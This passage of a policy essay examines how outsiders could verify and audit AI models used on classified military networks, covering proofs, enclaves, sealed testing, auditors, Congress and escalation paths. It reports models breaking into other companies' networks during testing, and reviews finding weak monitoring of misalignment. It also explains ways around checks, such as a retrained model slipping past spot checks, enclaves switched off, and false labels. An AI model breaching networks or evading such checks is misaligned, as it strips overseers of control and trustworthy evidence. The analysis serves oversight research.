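FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the same model normally, whereas an enclave adds a few per cent. But FlashProve's proof doesn't require trusting the chip's manufacturer, because it depends on mathematics rather than on a secret inside the hardware.

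A military could afford to generate these proofs. Proving a million requests of 1,024 tokens every day would require about 108 H100s and produce nearly 19 terabytes of proofs. Sampling would take far less computing power. The Department could hand over the log's root at midnight, an outsider could then choose 1 per cent of the entries at random, and the Department would have to prove only those. That would require one or two H100s, and nobody could know in advance which requests the outsider would pick.

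The other limits are more serious. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, which is a page or two of text and far too little for a file with millions of rows. It also proves the output of a special version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, and ordinary models round their calculations differently. When the researchers scored 192 replies from an ordinary version, none matched the whole-number version's preferred token at every position, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. So the Department would have to use the whole-number version for its real work.

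Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, adds that each FlashProve proof covers only one token by default, and that a reply cut short would still pass as complete. Sable covers every token and detects a shortened reply. However, its whole-number version of the model agrees with the original on the most likely token only 86.3 per cent of the time on a standard text.

The random-path method is fast because Anchuri and colleagues designed it only to catch a server that has substituted a model with substantially different behaviour. It might miss a model retrained just to refuse less, since that model would give the same answers to most questions.

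Another limitation of FlashProve is that it hides only the weights from the checker, who sees the question and answer. On a classified network, those are what the customer most needs to hide. NanoZK can also hide the prompt, but so far only for very small models. A filter is much smaller than the model it guards, so proving that a filter gave a hidden prompt a low score may become practical before similar proofs for the model itself.

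*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, calls zero-knowledge proofs early infrastructure. Ticong notes that FlashProve's code repository labels it an unmaintained research project, and that Anthropic has not announced plans to add FlashProve to its commercial services.

### Testing inside a sealed environment

Attestation can show that a filter is running, but learning whether it catches anything requires a test. The vendor doesn't want to hand over its model for the test, and the tester doesn't want to reveal the questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this a "mutual privacy problem", in which each party needs information that the other wants to keep private. The tester has reason to withhold the questions because, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a developer who knew them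 could train a model to behave safely only on the test.

An enclave can test a model while keeping the model and the test questions secret. Both parties inspect the attestation report, then send in the model and the questions in encrypted form. The enclave runs the test, releases only the results they agreed to share, and shuts down.

The UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, tried this with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the evaluation took under two hours once everything was in place. It was a trial run with no secrets to protect, because the model was GPT-2 and the biology questions were already public.

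In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) also had the enclave publish a signed score to a tamper-evident log, so that a user can later check that a reply came from the model that received that score. They ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters in an enclave on ordinary processors, at 1.84 tokens a second. This cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as on an unprotected GPU. Much of the extra cost came from the processors, which cost about 22 times as much as a GPU for the same work even without an enclave.

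In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported the first test in which one organisation's commercial model and another's private questions both stayed secret. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on an H100. The questions, on subjects such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, came from MLCommons, a benchmarking organisation that had held them back so that no model had processed them before. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) encrypted the questions and evaluated the answers. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5 per cent, a figure they took from a 2023 Nvidia article. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

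The test still required AVERI to trust Google. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code inside the enclave because some of it was proprietary, and it accepted the arrangement knowing this. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. Google therefore supplied the model under test, the cloud and part of the proof that the cloud was working properly.

Sealed testing could be valuable on a military network because vendors lack real examples of prohibited requests. An evaluator could bring classified examples into the enclave and measure how many prohibited requests the classifier misses and how many lawful ones it flags. The vendor would receive the two percentages without seeing the prompts. But sealed testing would not stop the classifier from giving the same score to a request that is lawful in one command and unlawful in another.

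### Inspecting warheads without seeing them

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. A country that has agreed to dismantle nuclear warheads must convince foreign inspectors that the warheads it presents are real, without revealing how it builds them. The usual approach is an information barrier, a device that takes secret measurements but displays only pass or fail. The country worries that the device will store the measurements, and the inspectors worry that the country has rigged the display.

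Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a method that never records the secret. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated key parts of the idea. Boaz Barak now works on safety at OpenAI.

*ZKPs* (2020) uses photographic film to explain how inspectors can check that a warhead is genuine. The host prepares two films, each already exposed with the negative image of a genuine warhead, and seals them in boxes. The inspectors place a known warhead in front of one box and the object under test in front of the other, then shine radiation through both. If the object is genuine, each positive image cancels its negative and both films come out plain grey, revealing nothing about the design.

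A cheating host could prepare one film to match a fake. But if the inspectors choose at random which film goes behind which object, the fake will get the wrong film half the time, and a picture will appear. After ten separate tests, the host's chance of escaping detection is 1 in 1,024.

Warhead inspection and AI inspection both give the inspector a limited answer about a large secret, and both depend on a trustworthy reference. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) notes that every such measurement is only as good as its template. If the known warhead is a fake, a matching fake will pass. Similarly, if the approved AI filter is weak, a matching hash proves only that the weak filter is running.

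Missing items are also a problem in both fields. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a prototype that would let countries track declared warheads and prove compliance without publishing operational details. The system would not include a warhead that a country never declared, just as the Merkle tree does not include an unlogged request.

The comparison fails because a warhead is a physical object that a government cannot copy overnight and that stays the same between inspections. An administrator can copy a model in hours, and an unlawful search may be over in seconds. Inspectors can also measure radiation to tell whether an object is a warhead, whereas the legality of a search depends on whom the analyst wants to find and why.

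A vendor or domestic auditor also has less leverage than an arms inspector. Countries usually accept arms inspections because they get to inspect the other side in return. If the United States turned away Russian inspectors, Russia could turn away American ones. A vendor or auditor has no arsenal for the Pentagon to inspect, so it has little to withhold if the Pentagon refuses access.

### What the customer can still do

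Enclaves were designed for people who rent computers from a company they do not fully trust. Trask and colleagues explain that the protection holds unless the company running the machine colludes with the chip's manufacturer. On a classified network, the operator may be the government, which has much more influence over an American chip company than an ordinary cloud provider does. Researchers have also found ways to defeat these chips' protections, and physical possession of the machine makes many attacks easier.

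The customer can avoid the whole system by not using it. Whoever launches an enclave can turn it off, and on an air-gapped network the evidence leaves the building only if somebody carries it out. A missing report might mean someone disabled the filter, or just that a cable failed. An operator with something to hide would therefore do better to send nothing, unless the agreement treats a missing report as a failed check.

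Even honest and complete evidence cannot show that the rules are adequate. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that, for any non-trivial class of dangerous behaviour, no guardrail algorithm that inspects programs before running them can block every program in the class and allow all others. The result is more limited than the title suggests, because a guardrail can still block everything dangerous if it may also block some harmless programs. A narrow rule, such as refusing any dataset with a certain label, is also easy to check exactly.

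But the label might be false. If the analyst marks the Ohio file as foreign, the chip will correctly report that the approved filter was running and the log will preserve the false label, so nothing in the record would look suspicious.

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) asks whether a third party could later determine which rule applied, whether the filter ran, and which person or service was responsible for the decision. Signed versions, attestation and logs can show much of this. But the paper does not claim that technical records alone can establish compliance, which also depends on the law, the organisation's procedures and human judgement.

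The last limit is that a failed check does not show what went wrong. If a server's report doesn't match the approved hash, an engineer may have installed a security update without telling anyone, or someone may have removed the filter. If the system shuts down automatically, a harmless update could take it offline during an air raid. If it sends an alert and keeps running, a search the filter would have blocked could continue until someone with access to the server and the authority to stop the search finds out what happened.

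## Who can audit a classified deployment, and with what authority?

To find out what happened with the Ohio file, an investigator would need the log of the analyst's prompts, the command's purchase records, and the orders explaining why the command wanted to follow those people. The Department of Defense holds nearly all of these records. The investigator would also need a security clearance, enough expertise to test the model and its filters, and a job that does not depend on the people under investigation.

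No existing body clearly has all of these. Government auditors have a legal right to most of the records but little public experience with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The reviewers who have examined such models most closely work for private non-profits, and a company can refuse them access. The table compares six candidates, none of which is known to have reviewed a frontier model in use on a classified network.

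| Candidate | Access to classified records | Independence | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon inspector general | Broad, but the defence secretary can stop audits of some sensitive subjects | The president appoints and can dismiss the inspector general | Can subpoena contractors' documents; can only recommend changes |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Broad, but weaker for intelligence work | Works for Congress; the president cannot dismiss its head | Can sue an agency for records; can only recommend changes |
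| Pentagon's operational test office | The Department's test data and related records | The president appoints its director, who reports to the defence secretary and Congress | Approves test plans for major weapons and reports the results |
| Congressional committees | Mostly what the executive branch hands over | A separate branch of government, run by the majority party | Can subpoena witnesses, withhold money and write laws |
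| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | What companies and agencies agree to share | Part of the Department of Commerce | Cannot compel anyone |
| Cleared private auditors | What the vendor and the Department both allow | Depends on who pays them and who can edit their reports | Only those in their contracts |

### Government auditors and their right to records

An inspector general investigates waste and wrongdoing within an agency. Under the Inspector General Act of 1978, the Pentagon's inspector general can read the Department's records and subpoena a contractor's documents. But the defence secretary can stop an audit on national security grounds if it involves sensitive operational plans, intelligence or several other subjects. The inspector general must then inform Congress.

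The office has investigated people at the top of the Department. In December 2025, it reported that Hegseth had broken Department policy by using the Signal messaging app to share details of a planned strike. Hegseth declined an interview. Signal had automatically deleted some of the messages, so the investigators relied partly on the text that *The Atlantic* had published. An inspector general looking into the Ohio file would also be missing records if the command had not kept its logs, and would probably have no published copy to use instead.

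The Pentagon inspector general's legal powers are stronger than the position's protection against dismissal. In January 2025, Trump dismissed the incumbent and more than a dozen other inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

Much of the office's work on military suppliers concerns money. Toh and Gledhill (2025), in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, count more than 20 reports since 1998 on contractors overcharging the Pentagon. They also describe an audit of the Army's augmented-reality headsets, which Microsoft was developing under an Other Transaction agreement worth up to $22 billion. Four years after the award, the auditors found that officials had still not defined how acceptable the headsets had to be to soldiers, and warned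 that the Army could waste almost the whole sum. The audit shows that the office can examine this kind of agreement and find a basic failure in it. But misuse of a purchased dataset would be harder to detect than a missing requirement, and would need to be found in much less than four years.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies for Congress. Its head serves a 15-year term, which makes it the most independent of the government's permanent auditors. GAO can sue an agency that withholds records, but not over activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. That exception could cover much of an analyst's ordinary work.

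By law, most prototype agreements with payments above $5 million have also long had to let GAO examine the company's records, though officials can waive the requirement. Anthropic's records would not include the Department's prompts to Claude Gov, so GAO would have to get those from the Department.

### Fewer people to test what the Department buys

The Pentagon's operational test office checks whether weapons work under realistic combat conditions. It could tell commanders how often a model mistakes a fuel truck for a missile launcher, but it has no obvious reason to ask whose phones are in a purchased dataset. Its duties also centre on major weapons programmes, so it might never review a general-purpose model that the Pentagon bought for analysis.

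In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. Toh and Gledhill report that retired military leaders warned the cuts would lead to more failures in battle. More broadly, Toh and Ayoub (2026) write in *The Business of Military AI* that the Pentagon has sharply cut back its efforts to test major weapons and to assess the risk of harming civilians. Both work at the Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for stronger civil liberties protections.

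Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum made the shortage of testers more serious by giving a new Barrier Removal Board the power to waive tests. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on the memo, points out that retirements, buyouts and layoffs are depleting the workforce that manages the Department's purchases. To waive a test responsibly, an official has to know what it might catch, and fewer people are left who can explain that.

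Even a fully staffed office might lack the information it needs. Toh and Ayoub doubt that the Pentagon can always get the data to check and monitor its suppliers' proprietary systems. In one case that gives their concern some support, the Army's chief technology officer found that a battlefield communications system from Anduril, Palantir and other companies was a "black box", and that the Army could not control who had access to what. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) also reports that the Army now says it has mitigated the problems. A technically knowledgeable insider found the weakness, and the Army had the authority and the motive to press for a repair. The motive would be weaker if the weakness let a command do something it wanted to do.

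The Department runs its own tests of new Claude models before deployment, but an audit of the red lines would have to examine how people used the models afterwards.

### Agreements that are hard to find

An auditor first has to learn that an agreement exists. Other Transaction agreements do not appear on USASpending.gov, the government's main public spending website, because they fall outside the standard procurement rules. The public could look them up in a separate procurement database, but the Trump administration has been phasing out anonymous access to it. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that in February 2026 the database's website began redirecting visitors to a system that requires a login.

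Poulson used these records to find a $3.5 million OpenAI contract to train staff at Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, on AI platforms. The contract had received almost no public attention, although OpenAI had been paid more under it than the $2 million the Pentagon had so far committed under the widely publicised "$200 million" award. It was active when OpenAI announced that the Department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services. Cyber Command is separate from the NSA, but the two have traditionally shared a commander. Training staff is different from supplying a model for surveillance, and nothing suggests that the contract broke OpenAI's promise. But an auditor checking that promise would want to know about the contract, and would miss it by working only from the classified-network agreement.

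The records can also contain false entries. Poulson describes a security researcher who inserted two invented $1 payments to OpenAI into official databases to demonstrate a weakness, then reported the weakness. The false entries were still there when Poulson wrote.

These gaps also affect Congress. Committees can compel testimony and withhold money, which gives them more power over the Pentagon than any auditor has, but they have to know what to ask about. According to Toh and Ayoub, the Pentagon often hides from Congress even basic facts about which AI systems it is adopting, how well they work, and whether their use follows the laws of war. The military's AI inventories are secret, although its unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 projects in 2023.

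The Senate's version of the fiscal 2026 defence bill would also have given Congress less warning of certain Other Transaction agreements, by letting the Department inform the defence committees "at the time" it made them instead of 30 days earlier. A committee told on the day of signing can still hold a hearing, but it can no longer insist on audit rights before the terms are settled.

Individual legislators have less power than committees. Senator Warren could ask Hegseth for the xAI agreement, but a single senator generally cannot issue a subpoena, and a committee controlled by the president's party may not want to embarrass him. Without staff who hold the right clearances and understand the technology, members of Congress also have to accept the Department's explanation of its logs.

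### Reviewers who need an invitation

The Pentagon gets some of its advice about AI risk from the companies it would have to scrutinise. Under the 2025 prototype contracts, all four vendors were to forecast the dangers of future models and run simulated crises for military staff. Google was also to lead seminars on "responsible AI", according to The Intercept.

Heidy Khlaaf objected to AI vendors assessing their own risks. She said their predictions so far had offered little evidence and focused on risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race and speculative threats to human existence. She also questioned whether they were fit to help build safeguards at all, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing. Her broadest argument was that when vendors decide which risks are acceptable in matters of life and death, they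 take over a decision that belongs to the public.

A vendor's forecast can still be useful, since its engineers know things about the model that nobody else does. Khlaaf's argument is much stronger against treating the forecast as an audit than against using it at all. An official who championed the purchase would have much the same conflict of interest as the vendor.

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the government body with the most relevant expertise. It tests models under voluntary arrangements with developers. In September 2025, OpenAI credited CAISI with finding two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. The company said it had fixed them.

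An executive order of June 2, 2026 expanded this kind of voluntary testing by inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days with their most powerful models before release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the NSA, NIST and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency will build a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify. But the order creates no power to license or block a model, as Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) explains. Because the testing ends at release, nobody would learn from it how an Army command used a model six months later, even if the NSA might learn a great deal about the model's hacking ability.

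CAISI is not fully independent of the industry. Paul Christiano headed safety there from 2024 to 2026 and still advises it, according to the introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on the committee that governs OpenAI's safety and security practices. The center would have to keep him away from any audit of OpenAI's work for the Pentagon, even though he has publicly expressed alarm about the risks of AI. Few people have this much expertise, and many of them have worked for a vendor or advise one.

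### What private reviewers have found at AI companies

The best public evidence of what private auditors can do comes from METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities and risks of AI models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment in July 2026. They agreed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

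This correction was valuable because a reader who knew only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have taken that as an endorsement of the safeguards. But Jurkovic and colleagues had only the company's internal report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or removed any passage. To its credit, it did neither, though another company with that power might use it.

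METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, also found flaws in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its working safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Neither review examined a classified customer's use of a model.

Reviewers who are given more access can also have more of their findings censored. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data, and also interviewed its staff, to study how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, because it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly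 freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that one sceptic complained the published report was "missing too much".

METR secured the right to disclose that its report had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. An auditor of a military network could ask for the same right. The public might then learn that the auditor had found violations, or that the finding rested on evidence the Department would not release, without learning the names of any targets.

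METR also used its access to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that the risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A reviewer who depends on a company for access can evidently still publish an unwelcome conclusion.

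METR's dependence on the companies it evaluates remains a weakness. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but the companies give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic has since promised six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers, and compared the arrangement to the resident examiners who work inside large banks. Mother Jones considers the arrangement far less independent than bank examination because Anthropic decides how much access to give.

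An audit team can also be too small. *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, in Global Security Mag, quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who welcomed the arrangement but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects a team that small to spend most of its time keeping up with the company's internal documents.

Giving a reviewer the same access as an Anthropic employee would be unusually generous, but almost useless for auditing classified work, because Anthropic's own employees cannot read the Department's prompts to Claude Gov. The reviewer could study how Anthropic trained the model but would have to ask the Department for information about how it is used.

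The Department could hire outside auditors who already have security clearances. It already pays non-profit research centres such as MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, whose staff routinely do classified work. They could start sooner than a group without clearances, and some have long experience of testing military systems. But they would be auditing a major source of their own income. A contract that let GAO or a congressional committee choose the auditor and receive the full report would reduce this conflict of interest, although the Department would still control the clearances.

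### How many sessions an auditor would have to read

Nobody could read everything that passes through a busy network, so auditors would usually take a random sample. If a proportion p of sessions break a rule, the chance that a random sample of n sessions includes at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1 per cent of sessions break the rule, reviewing 300 sessions gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.99^300). When violations are rare and occur in a fraction p of sessions, the same chance requires reviewing roughly 3/p sessions. The table shows the reviewing time at five minutes a session.

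| Sessions that break the rule | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 25,000 hours |

One person could do the first review in a few days. The second would take the same person about 15 months, and the third more than 12 years. The last row matches the imaginary network described earlier, where 10 in every million requests were prohibited.

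These figures assume that reviewers recognise every violation they read. If they recognise only half, a sample of 300 has about a 78 per cent chance of catching at least one violation when 1 per cent of sessions break the rule, and reviewers need a sample of about 600 to get back to 95 per cent. If an unlawful request is worded exactly like a lawful one, reading more prompts will not help. The reviewer has to open the purchase records to find out whose phones are in the file, which takes longer than five minutes.

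A clean audit result is easy to over-interpret. Finding no violations in 300 sessions suggests that fewer than 1 per cent of sessions break the rule. On a network with a million sessions a day, that could still mean thousands of violations a day.

Auditors can do better by looking where violations are likely. Suppose they sample only the work on large sets of personal records, where 9 of every 20,000 requests are prohibited. They would need to review about 6,700 requests, which would take one person roughly 14 weeks. But they would miss anything outside that category, including records that an analyst had pasted into an ordinary-looking prompt.

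Random sampling is much worse at catching one person than at detecting a common practice. If one analyst out of 20,000 commits every violation, auditors who examine the complete accounts of 1,000 randomly chosen analysts have a 5 per cent chance of including that analyst. They would do better to start from complaints and classifier alerts, and to use random samples to estimate how many violations those sources miss.

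The auditor also has to choose the sample, because a command that picked its own 300 sessions could leave out the Ohio work. A sample can include only sessions that the system logged, so the auditor would need technical evidence that the log is complete.

### What Congress has required so far

Trump signed the fiscal 2026 defence act on December 18, 2025. It includes several AI provisions, but none of those Toh describes creates an outside auditor for models on classified networks. The most relevant, Section 6602, directs the heads of intelligence agencies to track how their AI performs, including its safety, "lawfulness" and accountability. Section 6603 requires testing standards along similar lines for models widely available to the public, such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

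The agency head responsible for using the AI therefore also has to evaluate it. These sections cover intelligence agencies, but the analyst with the Ohio file works for a regional military command. Toh and Gledhill had urged Congress to give the whole military some of the duties it was planning for intelligence agencies, including the duty to include privacy and data terms in AI contracts.

Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees when it waives Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. It must describe the affected weapons, give its reasons and say how long it expects the waiver to last. The committees can then ask questions about a particular weapon. The section does not limit how many waivers the Pentagon may grant, and it covers only waivers, so officials would not have to report a system under it if they decided that the system was not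 an autonomous weapon.

Two other provisions address narrower risks. Section 1513 requires the Department to plan for security risks such as tampering with a model's training data. Section 1654 bars the Department from buying missile interception as a subscription service and reserves targeting and launch decisions for federal employees and members of the armed forces. An investigator would at least know that a public official was accountable for a launch. Toh points out that Congress did not extend the subscription ban to surveillance and targeting software such as Palantir's Maven.

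The Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25 and its accompanying guidance, from October 2024, had gone further on paper. They told agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of risky AI systems, protect whistleblowers, and have an "independent reviewing authority" evaluate the systems. But agencies had sweeping discretion to waive these safeguards, so an agency head under pressure could avoid the independent review in the case that most needed it. The memorandum's future was uncertain in December 2025, and the new act neither closed nor endorsed these loopholes. Three months later, Toh and Ayoub warned that the Trump administration might weaken the rules further.

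Advocates hoped to use the fiscal 2027 defence act to add firmer rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a technology advocacy group, proposed a "five-second rule" to secure meaningful human control of AI weapons. Axios quoted the group as arguing that without a few seconds to think, an operator "can collapse into a rubber-stamping function".

A law requiring at least five seconds between an AI system's recommendation and a human's approval would be easy to audit, because a computer can record the interval. But operators could comply without thinking about the decision. The operators of Israel's Lavender system reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target, which would have satisfied the law, and still felt like a rubber stamp. Five seconds could also be too long for a crew defending a ship against an incoming missile, so the law would need exceptions, and somebody would have to check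 that commanders did not abuse them.

The same group wants Congress to verify AI systems thoroughly before the Pentagon awards a contract. That would move scrutiny earlier, to when Congress has the most influence over the terms. But Congress has few people who could do the testing and would probably have to ask GAO or hire outside experts. A check before the award would also not detect misuse of a model that had passed. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, another advocacy group, is pressing for better testing and more openness about the companies' dealings with the Pentagon.

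Congress had not completed the fiscal 2027 act by mid-November 2026, and there is no sign that any of these proposals had become law by early December.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an independent external auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

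At a White House meeting on December 3, the companies said they would form the internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the January date, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report carried by CNA.

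The accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose its own auditor and negotiate the scope of the audit. Listed companies also choose their own accountants, but those accountants follow common standards and answer to a regulator.

The accord does not mention classified work, so whether it applies there is open to interpretation. The passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) cover models "during training and deployment", which would include a model deployed on a military network. But the listed concerns are cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems unintentionally. None of these covers an analyst who uses an obedient model to track people in the United States. The published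 wording also gives auditors no security clearances and no right to enter government networks or obtain the Department's logs.

The accord also leaves out much of the supply chain. In May, the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with eight companies. Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which merged with xAI, have joined the accord, but Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle and Reflection have not. Palantir, which runs Maven, has not joined either, although two of its executives attended the White House event.

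OpenAI's auditor is the most likely to review anything connected to classified work, because OpenAI says it runs its own safeguards on the Department's cloud. The auditor could ask how many prohibited requests the classifiers miss there and who reads the alerts, but the Department would decide whether anyone was allowed to answer.

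## What would a working escalation path contain?

Even if the Department let OpenAI's auditor find out who reads the classifier's alerts, the auditor would still need to know what that person must do about them. An alert achieves nothing if the reader is allowed to leave it until next month, has nobody to send it to, or expects to lose a security clearance for raising it.

A working escalation path has seven parts:

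- The trigger is the event that starts the procedure, such as five alerts on one account in a day. It should be automatic, because a reviewer who may choose whether to start can avoid an awkward conversation by deciding that nothing happened.
- A named recipient has the clearance to read the prompts and does not answer to the commander whose unit sent them.
- Each step has a deadline, and missing it has a consequence, such as sending the case to a more senior official.
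- Somebody has the power to pause the use within hours. A pause on one account or dataset lets everyone else keep working.
- The appeal works in both directions. The command can challenge a pause, and the reviewer can challenge a superior who ignores a warning.
- The record preserves the alert, the evidence, the decision and the name of whoever made it, even if the alert was false.
- People who report a violation through the approved channel need protection against prosecution and against losing their jobs or clearances.

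An Anthropic executive's questions about a military operation became part of the Pentagon's case against the company. The executive apparently had no one officially assigned to receive the concern and no protection for raising it.

### Turner's rules for Google

Alex Turner drafted a path of this kind while he was a researcher at Google DeepMind. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he recounts that his campaign began in January 2026, after Homeland Security officers had killed at least two people. He first wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the parts of that department involved, and later tried to prevent the Pentagon contract. He wrote in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he resigned because he considered Google's restrictions "even weaker than OpenAI's". He then published his draft, worded for any AI company, as *A red line and oversight Framework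 for government AI contracts* (2026).

The draft has two red lines, which Turner calls standards. The standard on weapons bars the company's AI from any system that selects and attacks targets unless an identifiable person makes an independent judgement about each attack. A system fails if it produces recommendations too fast for anyone to evaluate, even if an officer approves every one. Defences against missiles already in flight are exempt, but strikes on the launchers are not. OpenAI's July principles are looser, because they let people set limits in advance and leave individual attacks to the software.

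The standard on profiling forbids using bulk data to produce profiles, risk scores or lists of identifiable people, unless an investigator already has specific facts about each person. For anyone on US soil, and for citizens and permanent residents anywhere, a judge must also approve the analysis. Purchased data counts as bulk data, and an agency cannot avoid the rule by using its own definition of "collection". Carson's question about Samsung phones in Tulsa would break this rule because the answer would be a list of people, regardless of how a lawyer classified the search. The rule is weaker abroad. In a war zone, the military could use the AI to identify previously unknown people, though any attack on them would have to meet the standard on weapons.

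Turner also ties what a customer may do to where the model runs. Work that might involve targeting or profiling would have to run in Google's cloud, or on the customer's premises with a permanent connection that lets Google monitor and suspend it. An air-gapped customer would get only narrow models for jobs such as translation or maintenance, with licences that expire after 12 months. Google therefore could not supply anything like Claude Gov, a general-purpose model that its maker cannot monitor.

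Before delivering a narrow model, researchers would remove its targeting and profiling abilities as far as they could. Turner does not expect them to remove everything, only enough that restoring those abilities would cost more than obtaining a general-purpose model elsewhere. The Pentagon already has several suppliers, so this standard is easy to meet, but meeting it is more likely to keep the company out of the misuse than to prevent it.

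### A review body that cannot block a contract

A seven-person Defense AI Review Body would apply the standards. At least four members would come from AI research, two from teams that work with government customers, and one from another field, such as the law of war. The body would review risky contracts before they were signed. It would have ten business days and could take ten more by issuing a written hold. If it missed the deadline, the contract could proceed.

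If they found that a contract broke a standard, they would report it to the company's chief scientist within two business days, but the finding would not stop the contract. The chief scientist would then have two more business days to accept the risk or refer it to the chief executive. Whichever of the two overrode the finding would have to give the body a written explanation within 30 days. An annual report to the company's AI employees would give the total number of overridden findings and include any override that most members still disagreed with. A vote of six members, or five on weapons, would send the dispute to a committee of the company's board, which would not have to act. Turner included the referral to the board partly as something to concede in negotiations.

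The body's one real power would be to approve or reject any change to the monitoring, classifiers and suspension tools that detect and stop violations, including their removal. The company could still adjust refusals and output filters for legitimate military work through its normal review. Google reportedly must change its filters at the government's request, and that obligation includes no such protection for monitoring.

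The body might be too small for the job. Seven members, each spending at least a fifth of their time on it, would equal at least 1.4 full-time people. With the minimum of four staff, the body would have the equivalent of at least 5.4 full-time people to watch contracts with armed forces, intelligence agencies, border forces and local police, though Turner lets it ask for more staff when the work grows.

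Turner also wants a neutral third party, agreed on by the company and the customer, to verify compliance. The Pentagon could reject every candidate, and the draft sets no deadline for choosing one. The draft requires the company to suspend service within 15 days if a customer obstructs monitoring, staff access or audit rights, but the two sides would probably dispute whether refusing to agree on an auditor counts as obstruction.

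The company promises to suspend the relevant service for government users of its ordinary commercial cloud within 72 hours of having good reason to suspect a violation. But for more sensitive contracts, it promises only to keep the technical ability to suspend service. The chief scientist and chief executive would decide whether to use that ability, and could restrict particular functions instead if a full shutdown might endanger people.

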